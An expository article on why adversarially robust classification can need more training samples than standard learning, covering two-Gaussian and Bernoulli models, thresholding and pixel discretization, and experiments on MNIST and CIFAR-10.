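# Data distributions under which adversarial robustness costs few extra training samples

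## Robust error, sample complexity and the gap between two Gaussian classes

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes each pixel of an image by an amount that no person would notice, and a network that recognised the original misclassifies the altered version. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect this weakness. They concluded that a model needs more training examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, and that the number depends on the distribution the data come from.

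Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on attacked versions of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Under attack, the network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. This gap suggested that robustness might require more training examples, since more data is the usual remedy when a network fits its training set but does poorly on new images.

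### Errors, norms and sample counts

A classifier's standard error is the share of fresh, unaltered inputs that it gets wrong. Its robust error is the share of fresh inputs that it gets wrong under at least one permitted change. For example, suppose a classifier looks at a single number and answers "positive" whenever the number is above zero. It correctly classifies an input of 0.3 whose true class is positive, but an adversary who may move the input by up to 0.5 can push it to −0.2 and flip the answer. This input counts towards the robust error but not the standard error. Leaving the input unchanged is always permitted, so the robust error is at least as large as the standard error.

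The attack radius ε, which was 0.5 above, is the size of the largest permitted change. With more than one coordinate, we must also specify how to measure that size. The sup norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single coordinate moves, so a sup-norm attack of radius ε can shift every coordinate at once, each by at most ε. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The two norms can differ greatly when the number of coordinates d (the ambient dimension) is large. In an image with d = 10,000 pixel values, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a change with sup norm 0.1 and Euclidean norm 10, while shifting a single pixel by 10 gives a change for which both norms are 10.

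Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. The robust sample-complexity gap is the number needed to reach a given robust error divided by the number needed to reach the same standard error on the same distribution. If a learner needs 50 examples to reach 1% standard error and 5,000 to reach 1% robust error, the gap is 100.

### Existence, samples and computation

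A trained classifier can fail under attack for several reasons, which discussions of robustness often conflate. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four: no robust classifier exists; one exists but finding it takes too much data; there is enough data but the computation is infeasible; or no one has found the right algorithm yet. Only the first three are properties of the learning problem, and a result about one of them can leave the other two unresolved.

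Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the distribution and the attack, not on the training data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives two cases in which the classes are Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. In both cases μ is at distance 6 from the origin, so the lowest possible error without an attack is the same tiny number. In the first case, μ has 6/√d in every coordinate. In the second, it has 6 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε = 6/√d. In the first case, it can shift both classes so that they are centred at the origin, and no classifier does better than chance. In the second, it can only reduce the one useful coordinate of the mean from 6 to slightly below 6, so an excellent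 robust classifier still exists.

Bubeck and colleagues give a simple upper bound on the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier when one exists. Suppose the learner knows that a finite list of candidates contains a good robust classifier. It tests every candidate on the sample, including under attack, and keeps the best. The chance that a bad candidate looks good shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. A list of 2^d candidates therefore requires on the order of d examples, but testing all of them is computationally infeasible for any d of practical interest.

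Learning a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when enough samples are available. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in which a linear separator is accurate and easy to learn but not robust. The difference between the classes that survives perturbation lies in a randomly chosen subspace, where both distributions match many moments of a Gaussian. A number of samples polynomial in d is enough to learn a robust classifier, but any algorithm that works by estimating averages over the data, as most standard ones do, needs exponentially many such estimates. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes similar tasks, based on cryptographic assumptions, in which an efficient robust classifier exists but learning one is computationally infeasible.

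The running time of robust learning also depends on the distribution. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a robust classifier when inputs come from a single standard Gaussian and few of them lie near the decision boundary of the labelling rule (at most a share Kr within Euclidean distance r, for every r). When Kr is no larger than the allowed excess error, the algorithm's running time nearly matches the best known for learning without robustness.

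Robust learning can also depend on the size of the model. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, assumes a routine that takes examples and returns the member of a fixed family of classifiers that best fits them under attack. For some very simple families, no learner that must return a single member can succeed with any amount of data, but a majority vote over many members, each trained on a random resample, does. The number of examples the vote needs is proportional to the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For some families, though, the number of calls to the training routine must be exponential in the VC dimension, no matter how many examples are available.

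The rest of the section is about samples.

### What a sup-norm attack costs a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the products and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. For weights w, input x and true label y = ±1, the score is y(w·x). The classifier is correct when the score is positive, and the adversary tries to make the score negative.

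Consider three coordinates with weights 3, −1 and 2. The adversary may move each coordinate by at most ε. If the label is positive, the best attack lowers the first coordinate by ε, raises the second by ε and lowers the third by ε. The score falls by 3ε + ε + 2ε = 6ε. No other choice does more damage, since each coordinate contributes its own separate loss and each is already at its limit. The same reasoning works for any number of coordinates, so the worst sup-norm attack lowers the score by exactly

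ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

An input with a score of 3 therefore survives in this little example as long as ε stays below 3/6 = 0.5.

The best Euclidean attack uses the whole budget along the weight vector, and the loss is ε times the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂. Here that length is √14, about 3.7, so the same input stays correctly classified up to a radius of about 0.8. The sum of absolute values is the dual norm of the sup norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

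The results below depend on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A small error in each weight barely changes the score on an ordinary input, because the errors have random signs and mostly cancel. Under a sup-norm attack the errors add up, because the adversary chooses the sign of each coordinate's shift based on the sign of its weight.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues proved this for about the simplest distribution available. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a spherical Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ has Euclidean length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The learner doesn't know θ. The obvious method is to average y·x over the training examples and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

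With a single training example, the weights are θ plus noise. On a fresh input, the terms from θ add up over the d coordinates to about d. The products of the noise in the weights and the noise in the input have random signs, so their sum is only of order σ²√d. The signal is larger than this noise as long as σ² is well below √d. Schmidt and colleagues set σ at a small multiple of the fourth root of d, which is about as noisy as the data can get under this condition, and proved that one example gives a standard error of at most 1%.

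With one training example, each learned weight is a value of size about 1 plus noise of a much larger size σ. The absolute weights sum to roughly 0.8σd, so an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score of d by about 0.8εσd. The score stays positive only if ε is below about 1.25/σ, a radius that shrinks towards zero as d grows. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. Withstanding a fixed ε therefore takes n of order ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ² is proportional to √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for 1% robust error at any ε up to 1/4. They also show that one example is still enough when ε is below a quarter of d^(−1/4), so robust learning needs more examples than standard learning only above that radius.

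The paper's main theorem applies to every learning algorithm, not just averaging. When the coordinates of the mean are random draws from a standard normal distribution, any algorithm given fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of nearly one half, whether or not the classifier is linear and however much computing power the learner has.

The bound holds because the adversary can cancel what the training examples reveal about θ. After n examples, what can be known about θ is a best guess and the uncertainty around it, which is symmetric. The adversary subtracts the guess from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at the origin, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of the guess exceeds ε in absolute value. With few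 examples, the guess has coordinates of size about √n/σ, and the largest of the d coordinates is bigger than that by a factor of order √(log d). Setting this largest coordinate equal to ε and solving for n gives the bound, including its logarithm. The adversary doesn't need to see the classifier, because one fixed shift per class works against every algorithm trained on the same examples.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, finds the same growth under Euclidean attacks whose radius is proportional to √d. The learner is a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples as part of its input and then classifies a new point without further training. One example is enough for standard prediction, but robust prediction needs on the order of √d to come equally close to the best achievable error. According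 to *Robust Alignment* (2026), on the order of √d unlabelled points can replace the extra labelled examples.

### A worked example with 10,000 coordinates

Take d = 10,000, let every coordinate of the mean be +1 or −1, and set the noise to 5, which is half the fourth root of d. For a linear classifier on Gaussian classes the robust error has an exact formula, which Dan and colleagues use throughout. It is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

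(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂).

For the one-example classifier, w·θ is about 10,000, the Euclidean length of the weights is about 510 and the sum of their absolute values is about 40,700. With ε = 0, the formula gives 10,000 / 2,550, or 3.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to a standard classification error of about 4 in 100,000. The classifier is therefore very accurate without an attack. But an attack lowers a typical input's score of 10,000 by 40,700ε, which brings it to about zero when ε reaches 0.25.

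| Weights from | Sum of absolute weights | ε that a typical input survives | Largest ε with robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 40,700 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average of 25 examples | 11,700 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| The true mean | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The last row shows whether a robust classifier exists for this distribution. Dan and colleagues restate a theorem that identifies the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes. When all coordinates of the mean have the same size and the noise is the same in every coordinate, that classifier is the one along the true mean. So 1% robust error is achievable only up to an ε of about 0.88. Between 0.10 and 0.88, such a classifier exists, but training on the single example does not produce it.

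The classifier trained on one example misclassifies 4 in 100,000 inputs without an attack, but more than 99.99% under attack at ε = 0.5. Training on ten examples typically brings the robust error at that radius below 1%.

The number of training examples needed for robustness grows with the dimension d. When d is 10,000 and the noise is 5, averaging needs about 5 examples for a typical input to be classified correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε = 0.5. If d rises to 1,000,000 and the noise to about 16, which keeps it at half the fourth root of d, one example still gives almost the same standard error as before, but robustness now takes about 48. A hundredfold increase in dimension therefore raises the number of examples needed for robustness about tenfold.

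These figures apply only to the averaging recipe. The lower bound for all algorithms has loose constants, and at d = 10,000 with noise 5 it doesn't rule out that a single example is enough at any ε up to 1. The bound is useful mainly for showing how the number of examples needed grows with d.

### What it means for the gap to disappear

The gap compares the number of examples the best learner needs to reach a target error, such as 1%, in standard error with the number it needs to reach the same target in robust error. Both counts are for a fixed attack norm, radius ε and family of distributions, with one distribution for each dimension d. There is no gap if the robust count is at most a constant times the standard count, where the constant does not depend on d. The two-Gaussian model has a gap at a fixed small ε, because the ratio of the robust count to the standard count grows like √d up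 to a logarithm.

Each condition held fixed matters. A classifier that meets the robust target has to exist, or the second count is infinite for a reason unrelated to data. Schmidt and colleagues make the same reservation when they ask whether wider gaps are possible. The radius has to be stated because the gap disappears at a small enough radius, even for two Gaussian classes. The kind of learner also matters because, when features take only two values, a linear classifier still needs about √d times as many samples to be robust, while a slightly non-linear one needs no extra samples.

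The number of extra samples that robustness requires can also depend on how error is measured. Dan and colleagues count errors in excess of the best achievable, separately for the standard and the robust problem. For Gaussian classes with unit noise under Euclidean attack, the two excesses stay within a constant factor of each other when the attack radius ε is at most of order 1 divided by the length of the mean. At larger radii, with means far enough apart, the ratio of robust to standard excess can grow polynomially or even exponentially in the dimension d. The attack in effect pulls the classes together, so more inputs lie near the boundary and the same mistake in the weights causes more errors.

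*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that the number of examples sufficient for every distribution is the same for robust and ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. That number is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, whatever changes the adversary may make. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is about d, so the guarantee is of order d examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian result is consistent with this, because two Gaussian classes need one example for standard error and about √d for robust error, and both numbers are below d. The gap between them is due as much to ordinary learning needing unusually few examples as to robust learning needing many.

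A gap in sample complexity can disappear because robust learning needs only the small number of examples that ordinary learning does, or because ordinary learning already needs a large number. If reaching 1% standard error takes d examples and reaching 1% robust error takes 3d, the gap is a factor of 3 and counts as having disappeared, although at d = 10,000 the learner still needs 30,000 examples for robust error.

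## Binary features: one sample and a threshold suffice

The lower bound for two Gaussian classes applies to every learning algorithm, so none can learn robustly there without extra samples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a slightly different distribution, whose coordinates take only the values +1 and −1. They modelled it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A single example from this distribution is enough for standard learning and, with one extra processing step, for robust learning too.

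### The Bernoulli model

The points in d dimensions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 are the corners of a hypercube. In the Bernoulli model, one corner θ, unknown to the learner, represents the positive class, and the opposite corner −θ represents the negative class. An input with label y starts at the corner yθ, and then each coordinate independently changes sign with probability 1/2 − τ. When τ is 1/2, every input lies exactly at its class's corner, and when τ is 0, the coordinates are fair coin flips that carry no information about the label.

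As with the Gaussian classes, the learner can multiply one training example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A fresh input multiplied by its own label is another noisy copy of θ. Two noisy copies agree in a coordinate when both kept the sign of θ or both changed it, which has probability

(1/2 + τ)² + (1/2 − τ)² = 1/2 + 2τ².

The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. It averages 4τ²d, with a standard deviation of about √d, so it is reliably positive once τ is a large enough multiple of d^(−1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example then gives a standard error of at most 1%.

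For example, let d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1. Each coordinate agrees with its corner 60% of the time, so two noisy copies agree 52% of the time. The score averages 5,200 − 4,800 = 400, with a standard deviation of 100. A negative score is four standard deviations below the mean, so the standard classification error is about 3 in 100,000. The general inequality behind the theorem is much looser and gives an upper bound of only 13.5% at these values. The Gaussian example with noise 5 had almost the same error because the signal-to-noise ratio in each coordinate is about 0.2 in both.

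### What robustness costs a linear classifier

All 10,000 weights of the one-example classifier are +1 or −1, so a sup-norm attack of radius ε can lower the score by 10,000ε. An attack with ε = 0.04 therefore reduces a typical score of 400 to zero, even though the two possible values of each coordinate differ by 2.

No other way of choosing the weights from one example does better on average. The example gives one value for each coordinate of θ, which is correct with probability 0.6, so the learner's best estimate of the coordinate is 0.2 times that value. In a fresh input, each coordinate multiplied by the label also averages 0.2 times the true value. A weight w can therefore add at most 0.2 × 0.2 × |w| = 0.04|w| to the expected score, while the attack subtracts ε|w|. If ε is above 0.04, the expected score under attack is negative for every choice of weights.

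More examples improve the estimates. With n examples, the best estimate of a coordinate is roughly τ√n in size, so the expected score per unit of weight is roughly τ²√n. This exceeds ε only when n is at least of order ε²/τ⁴, which is ε²d when τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form. For ε below 3τ, any linear classifier trained on fewer than about ε²d / log d examples has an expected robust error close to one half. Like the Gaussian bound, this one is too loose to rule out learning from a single example at d = 10,000.

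The factor d is larger than the √d of the Gaussian model, but the radius is on a different scale. Even if the learner knows θ, a weight of size |w| adds at most 2τ|w| to the expected score, so a linear classifier cannot withstand a radius much above 2τ. Schmidt and colleagues show that beyond 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it was trained on. Since τ shrinks like d^(−1/4), the largest useful ε does too, and ε²d is then of order √d, as in the Gaussian model. The distribution-free guarantee of Hanneke and Shaeiri doesn't help a linear learner beyond 3τ, because it only ensures an error close to that of the best classifier in the family.

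### Thresholding removes the cost

Now suppose the learner first replaces every coordinate by +1 if it is zero or more and by −1 otherwise. An adversary with ε = 0.9 can lower a coordinate from +1 to 0.1, but thresholding turns it back into +1. No coordinate can change sign when ε is below 1, so thresholding recovers the original input exactly. The one-example classifier therefore gives the same answer with or without an attack, and its robust error equals its standard error of 3 in 100,000.

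Schmidt and colleagues prove that when τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), thresholding followed by the one-example classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. One example is enough with or without the adversary, in any dimension, so the robust sample-complexity gap is 1. The guarantee can't extend to ε ≥ 1, because the adversary can then move every coordinate of every input to zero, which makes the two classes identical.

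For d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the radii compare as follows.

| Classifier | ε that a typical input survives | Largest ε with robust error of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from one example | 0.04 | 0.017 |
| Linear, from the average of 25 examples | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Linear, from the true corner θ | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Thresholding, then linear from one example | any below 1 | any below 1 |

A linear classifier built from the exact θ is much less robust than one that thresholds each feature first and is trained on a single example, because thresholding stops small perturbations to the features from adding up.

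### The general principle

The argument doesn't depend on the hypercube. Let T be any preprocessing map that the learner fixes before seeing the data. Suppose that, for every input x the distribution can produce, T sends x and all its permitted alterations to the same point. Let g be any classifier trained on the preprocessed examples, and let x be a fresh input with label y.

- If g classifies T(x) correctly, then g(T(x′)) = g(T(x)) = y for every permitted alteration x′, so the attack fails.
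- If g misclassifies T(x), the input already counts as an error without an attack.

The robust error of the combined classifier therefore equals the standard error of g on preprocessed data, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning on the preprocessed data, and adversarial training is unnecessary. If T fails on a fraction p of the inputs, the robust error is at most p higher than the standard error of g.

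The gap disappears if the preprocessed data are also about as easy to learn from as the original data. In the Bernoulli model the two are identical, since thresholding does not change an unperturbed input.

It matters that the learner fixes T in advance. A robust classifier is itself a map that sends most attack balls to a single point, the predicted label. Any examples the learner needs to find such a map count towards the sample complexity.

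The same principle works for attacks that are not defined by a norm. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, consider classifiers that identify a computer program's author. The adversary may rewrite the program without changing what it does, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. Their defence converts every program to a standard form before training and prediction, so all the rewritten versions get the same answer.

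In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) defend text classifiers against typos by giving groups of similar words a common code. Averaged over six language tasks, the language model BERT with these encodings classified 71.3% of inputs correctly under every permitted combination of typos. BERT with a typo corrector averaged 35.3%, even though it was tested against a simple attack that tries only some of the combinations.

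### When thresholding fails

Thresholding meets the conditions of the principle if the coordinate values lie farther from the threshold than the attack radius and the labels can still be learned from the thresholded data.

Some Gaussian coordinates lie close to the threshold, where a small perturbation can flip them. In the Gaussian example with d = 10,000, means of ±1 and noise 5, each coordinate thresholded at zero agrees with its class 58% of the time, so the thresholded data follow a Bernoulli model with τ of about 0.08. Training on one example still gives a standard error of about 0.6%. But about 8% of the coordinates of a typical input lie within 0.5 of zero, and an adversary with ε = 0.5 can flip any of them. About half of these count towards the correct class, and flipping that half lowers a typical score from 250 to about −530. The thresholded classifier withstands only about ε =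 0.16 on a typical input, while the one-example classifier without thresholding withstands 0.25.

On Gaussian data, T can satisfy the principle exactly only if it is constant. If two attack balls overlap, T must take the same value on both, and because Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere, a chain of overlapping balls connects any two points. Jones and colleagues face the same problem with words. "Aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt", so a perfectly stable encoding must give both words the same code. Through chains of shared typos, words such as "about" that share no typo with "at" must also get that code.

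However, a few coordinates near the cut-off do little harm. In the Bernoulli example, each flip lowers the score by 2, so the adversary must flip 200 coordinates, or 2% of them, to bring a typical score of 400 down to zero.

The attack radius has to be smaller than the distance from the cut-off to the nearer value, not just smaller than the distance between the values. Suppose the values are ±1 but the cut-off is at 0.8. Thresholding then turns +1 into −1 after a change of slightly more than 0.2. The best cut-off is halfway between the two values.

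The benefit of thresholding also depends on the norm. A Euclidean attack can concentrate its perturbation on a few coordinates and flip each one with a change of about 1, so thresholding no longer restores the original input. It still makes the attack harder. Erasing a typical score of 400 takes a perturbation of Euclidean length 4 without thresholding, but √200, or about 14, with it, because the attacker must flip 200 coordinates. Thresholding does nothing against an adversary who can replace some coordinates outright.

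Preprocessing can also remove the information that distinguishes the classes. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single pixel, whose value is near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 sends both classes to 1. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them, but only against attacks smaller than about 0.2. The paper also covers rounding to more than two values, using idealised images in which every pixel lies within Γ/8 of one of several reference values that are at least Γ apart. If the learner knows the reference values, rounding to the nearest one undoes any change smaller than 3Γ/8, because the altered pixel is still less than Γ/2 from its original reference value.

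Whether the labels can still be recovered after mapping the inputs depends on the task as well as the map. In an example from Jones and colleagues, giving the whole numbers 2 and 6 the same code is harmless for telling even numbers from odd ones, but not for finding the remainder after division by 3. In the extreme case, a map that sends every input to one point is perfectly robust but useless. Even when the labels can be recovered, learning them from thresholded inputs can take exponentially many examples, as it does for some classes that lie far apart.

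### A different gap that widens with more data

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analyse the same Bernoulli model. They train a standard linear model and a robust one on the same examples and compare their losses on unaltered inputs. The loss is the negative of the score, and each weight must stay within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1.

Both models start from the average of each coordinate over the training examples, after multiplying each example by its label. Standard training sets the weight to +1 or −1 according to the sign of this average. Robust training has to pay ε for each unit of weight, so it does the same only if the average is larger than ε in size, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. (The formula in the paper reverses the sign of such a weight instead of setting it to zero. This doubles the difference between the models but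 doesn't affect when it grows or shrinks.)

With d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the difference develops like this:

- After one example, every average is +1 or −1, so robust training drops nothing and the two models are identical.
- After 101 examples, the averages cluster around ±0.2, and about 15% of them are smaller than 0.1 in size. Most of these have the right sign, so dropping them lowers the average score, by about 220 from roughly 1,920.
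- After 401 examples, only about 2% of the averages are that small, and the difference is down to about 40.

Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, apart from small oscillations. If ε is below 2τ, the difference first widens and then shrinks to zero. If ε is 2τ or more, it keeps widening towards a limit above zero, because many or all of the averages settle at sizes that robust training drops. A follow-up paper, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), studies the robust model alone and shows that, for Gaussian classes, more data can increase its loss on unaltered inputs.

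Schmidt and colleagues, in contrast, count the examples needed to reach a given error under attack. Two models can differ more in loss without differing in error. After 101 examples in the case above, each model's average score is more than 15 standard deviations above zero, so in practice neither makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. Both models are linear, so the result doesn't apply to a learner that thresholds its inputs first.

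## Thresholding and pixel quantization on real images

In the Bernoulli model, thresholding removes the need for extra training samples to achieve robustness because every coordinate lies far from the cut-off and the thresholded data are as easy to learn from as the originals. MNIST nearly meets both conditions. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 (black), 8% are near 1 (white), and the rest lie fairly evenly in between, which leaves about 80 grey pixels in an image of 784. Photographs have many more intermediate values, so they could fail both conditions.

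### Two fixed channels on MNIST

Schmidt and colleagues tested their theory by replacing the first layer of a small convolutional network with a fixed one. This layer turns each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, into two numbers, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). If ε is 0.1 and the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, the result is 0 for pixel values below 0.1, rises linearly between 0.1 and 0.9, and stays at 0.8 above that. Changing a fully black or white pixel by up to 0.1 then has no effect on the result, but changing a grey pixel does.

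They used both ordinary and adversarial training on nested, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, with and without this layer. Networks with the fixed layer needed significantly fewer training images to do well under attack, though the paper shows the accuracies only as curves. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer nearly matched the best robustness known in 2018, with no change to the training algorithm.

The original network could have learned the same two filters, so the fixed layer only restricts what the network can compute. It reduces the number of training samples needed because the network does not have to learn the filters from data. Adversarial training seems to learn something similar when it has enough images. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the leading adversarially trained network did not do much better than simple binarization of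 the input.

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues saw no significant difference between networks with and without the threshold filters.

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much robustness depends on where the thresholds lie. It studies classifiers that compare each pixel with several evenly spaced thresholds and look up the resulting bits in memory tables. The accompanying table gives the share of MNIST pixels that a sup-norm attack of radius 0.15 can push across at least one threshold.

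| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels the attack can affect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 100% |

The jump occurs at six thresholds because the lowest threshold is then 1/7, or about 0.143, which a black pixel can reach. But going from one threshold to six changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than half a percentage point.

Fitting the thresholds to the data can make a classifier less robust. One of the classifiers normally places its thresholds where each pixel's training values are most common, so small changes often cross them. Random noise of size 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With evenly spaced thresholds, its accuracy stayed at about 94%.

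### Codewords chosen from the data

In a 2018 study of pixel discretization, Chen and colleagues asked whether rounding pixels to more than two values, chosen to suit the dataset, would protect photographs. They call these values codewords. In a colour image, each pixel and each codeword is a triple of red, green and blue levels from 0 to 255.

The first method makes the most common pixel value in the training images a codeword, discards all pixels within a distance r of it, and repeats until there are k codewords. The second method, k-medoids, starts from k random pixel values and swaps them for others as long as this reduces the total distance between pixels and their nearest codewords. With either method, the defence replaces each pixel of a new image with the nearest codeword before classification.

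Like a single threshold, quantization stops an attack only if the codewords are far apart and the pixels are close to them, but a few distant codewords erase detail. Chen and colleagues illustrate this conflict with one-pixel images whose range of values is divided into m narrow stripes with alternating labels. With far fewer than m codewords, stripes with different labels share a codeword and accuracy drops. If there are about m codewords, neighbouring ones are so close that a small change can move a pixel from one to the next.

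Tests of the defence used five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a subset of ImageNet (photographs in about a thousand categories). The table shows accuracy under sup-norm attack before and after adding k-medoids discretization to an already trained network.

| Dataset | Codewords | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
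|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.0% → 75.4% (ε = 0.3) | 92.7% → 97.2% (ε = 0.3) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.0% → 48.4% (ε = 0.1) | 71.5% → 73.6% (ε = 0.1) |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 4.2% → 8.6% (ε = 2/255) | 45.5% → 46.7% (ε = 8/255) |
| GTSRB | 300 | 7.8% → 14.6% (ε = 8/255) | 74.3% → 75.6% (ε = 8/255) |
| ImageNet | 300 | 27.5% → 33.8% (ε = 1/255) | 5.2% → 12.2% (ε = 4/255) |

On MNIST, discretizing pixels to two codewords provides most of the robustness. It also helps on Fashion-MNIST, but an ordinary network with discretization is far less robust than an adversarially trained one without it, and discretization lowers the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 82.5%. On the three colour datasets, discretization adds at most seven percentage points to robust accuracy.

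Changing the number of codewords doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues retrained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on discretized images, with codewords from the first method, and attacked them at ε = 2/255:

| Codewords | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| No discretization | 95.0% | 4.2% |

With 300 codewords, the method only required them to be more than 16 levels apart. A change of 8 or 9 levels can then switch a pixel from its exact codeword to another, and a pixel halfway between two codewords switches after almost any change.

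Chen and colleagues also estimated how many discretized images an attacker can produce from one original. In the median MNIST image, only 47 of the 784 pixels can switch, which gives 2^47 possible images. For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords, the number is about 300^276.

When few pixels can switch, trying every combination can prove robustness. Chen and colleagues list the codewords an attack could reach for each pixel, run the network on every combination, and count the image as certified if the answer is always correct. On MNIST this gave a certified robust accuracy of 96.4% at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method, which was much more complicated. At ε = 0.3 certified accuracy was only 4.3%, mainly because 95.7% of the images had too many combinations to check. The method found an actual failure in 0.02% of the images.

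On CIFAR-10, a network adversarially trained on images discretized with 50 codewords withstood attacks on nearly 100% of the training images but on no more than 50% of the test images. Schmidt and colleagues found about the same gap without discretization, so the codewords did not make robustness noticeably easier to learn from the available images.

### Changing the images before the attack

Datasets differ in many ways besides their pixel values, so comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 can't show how much the pixel values matter. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) changed the pixel values within each dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable, then trained and attacked separate networks on each altered dataset.

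They made MNIST less binary by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the larger of the average and the original value, which blurs the edges of the strokes. For CIFAR-10 they did the opposite and pushed pixel values towards 0 and 1 with the formula

new value = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2.

The saturation level p controls how strong the effect is. At p = 2 the image doesn't change. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.91 at p = 16, and as p goes to infinity, every value above 0.5 goes to 1.

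| Dataset version | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite p | 80.3% | 79.7% |

The attack radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 8 lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network by less than two percentage points and nearly doubled the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one.

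On the original CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 90.3% of the training images but only 43.2% of the test images. Adversarial training on the fully saturated images raised these figures to 99.9% and 79.7%. Ordinary training on the saturated images reached 99.9% training accuracy and 80.3% test accuracy without an attack. With the same number of training images, robust learning therefore did about as well as ordinary learning, as the preprocessing principle predicts for binary inputs. However, ordinary learning had become harder because full saturation removes information.

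This result is consistent with the failure of discretization on CIFAR-10 because the order of the steps is different. Ding and colleagues saturate the images before the attack, so the adversary starts from pixels at 0 or 1. In a real defence, the adversary changes the original photograph before it is rounded. Chen and colleagues tested the second order with the same rounding, a cut-off of 0.5 in each colour channel, and with adversarial training at the same radius of 8/255. Their network was 78.4% accurate on unaltered images and 38.3% accurate under attack, compared with 80.0% and 79.7% for the adversarially trained network of Ding and colleagues. If a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 190 of them would lie within 8/255 of the cut-off, where an attacker could flip them.

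The saturation experiment shows that robust learning takes few extra training samples when the data are nearly binary, even if the pictures are complicated. But because the two orders differ, it doesn't give a way to make classifiers robust on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues tested several explanations for the changes in robustness.

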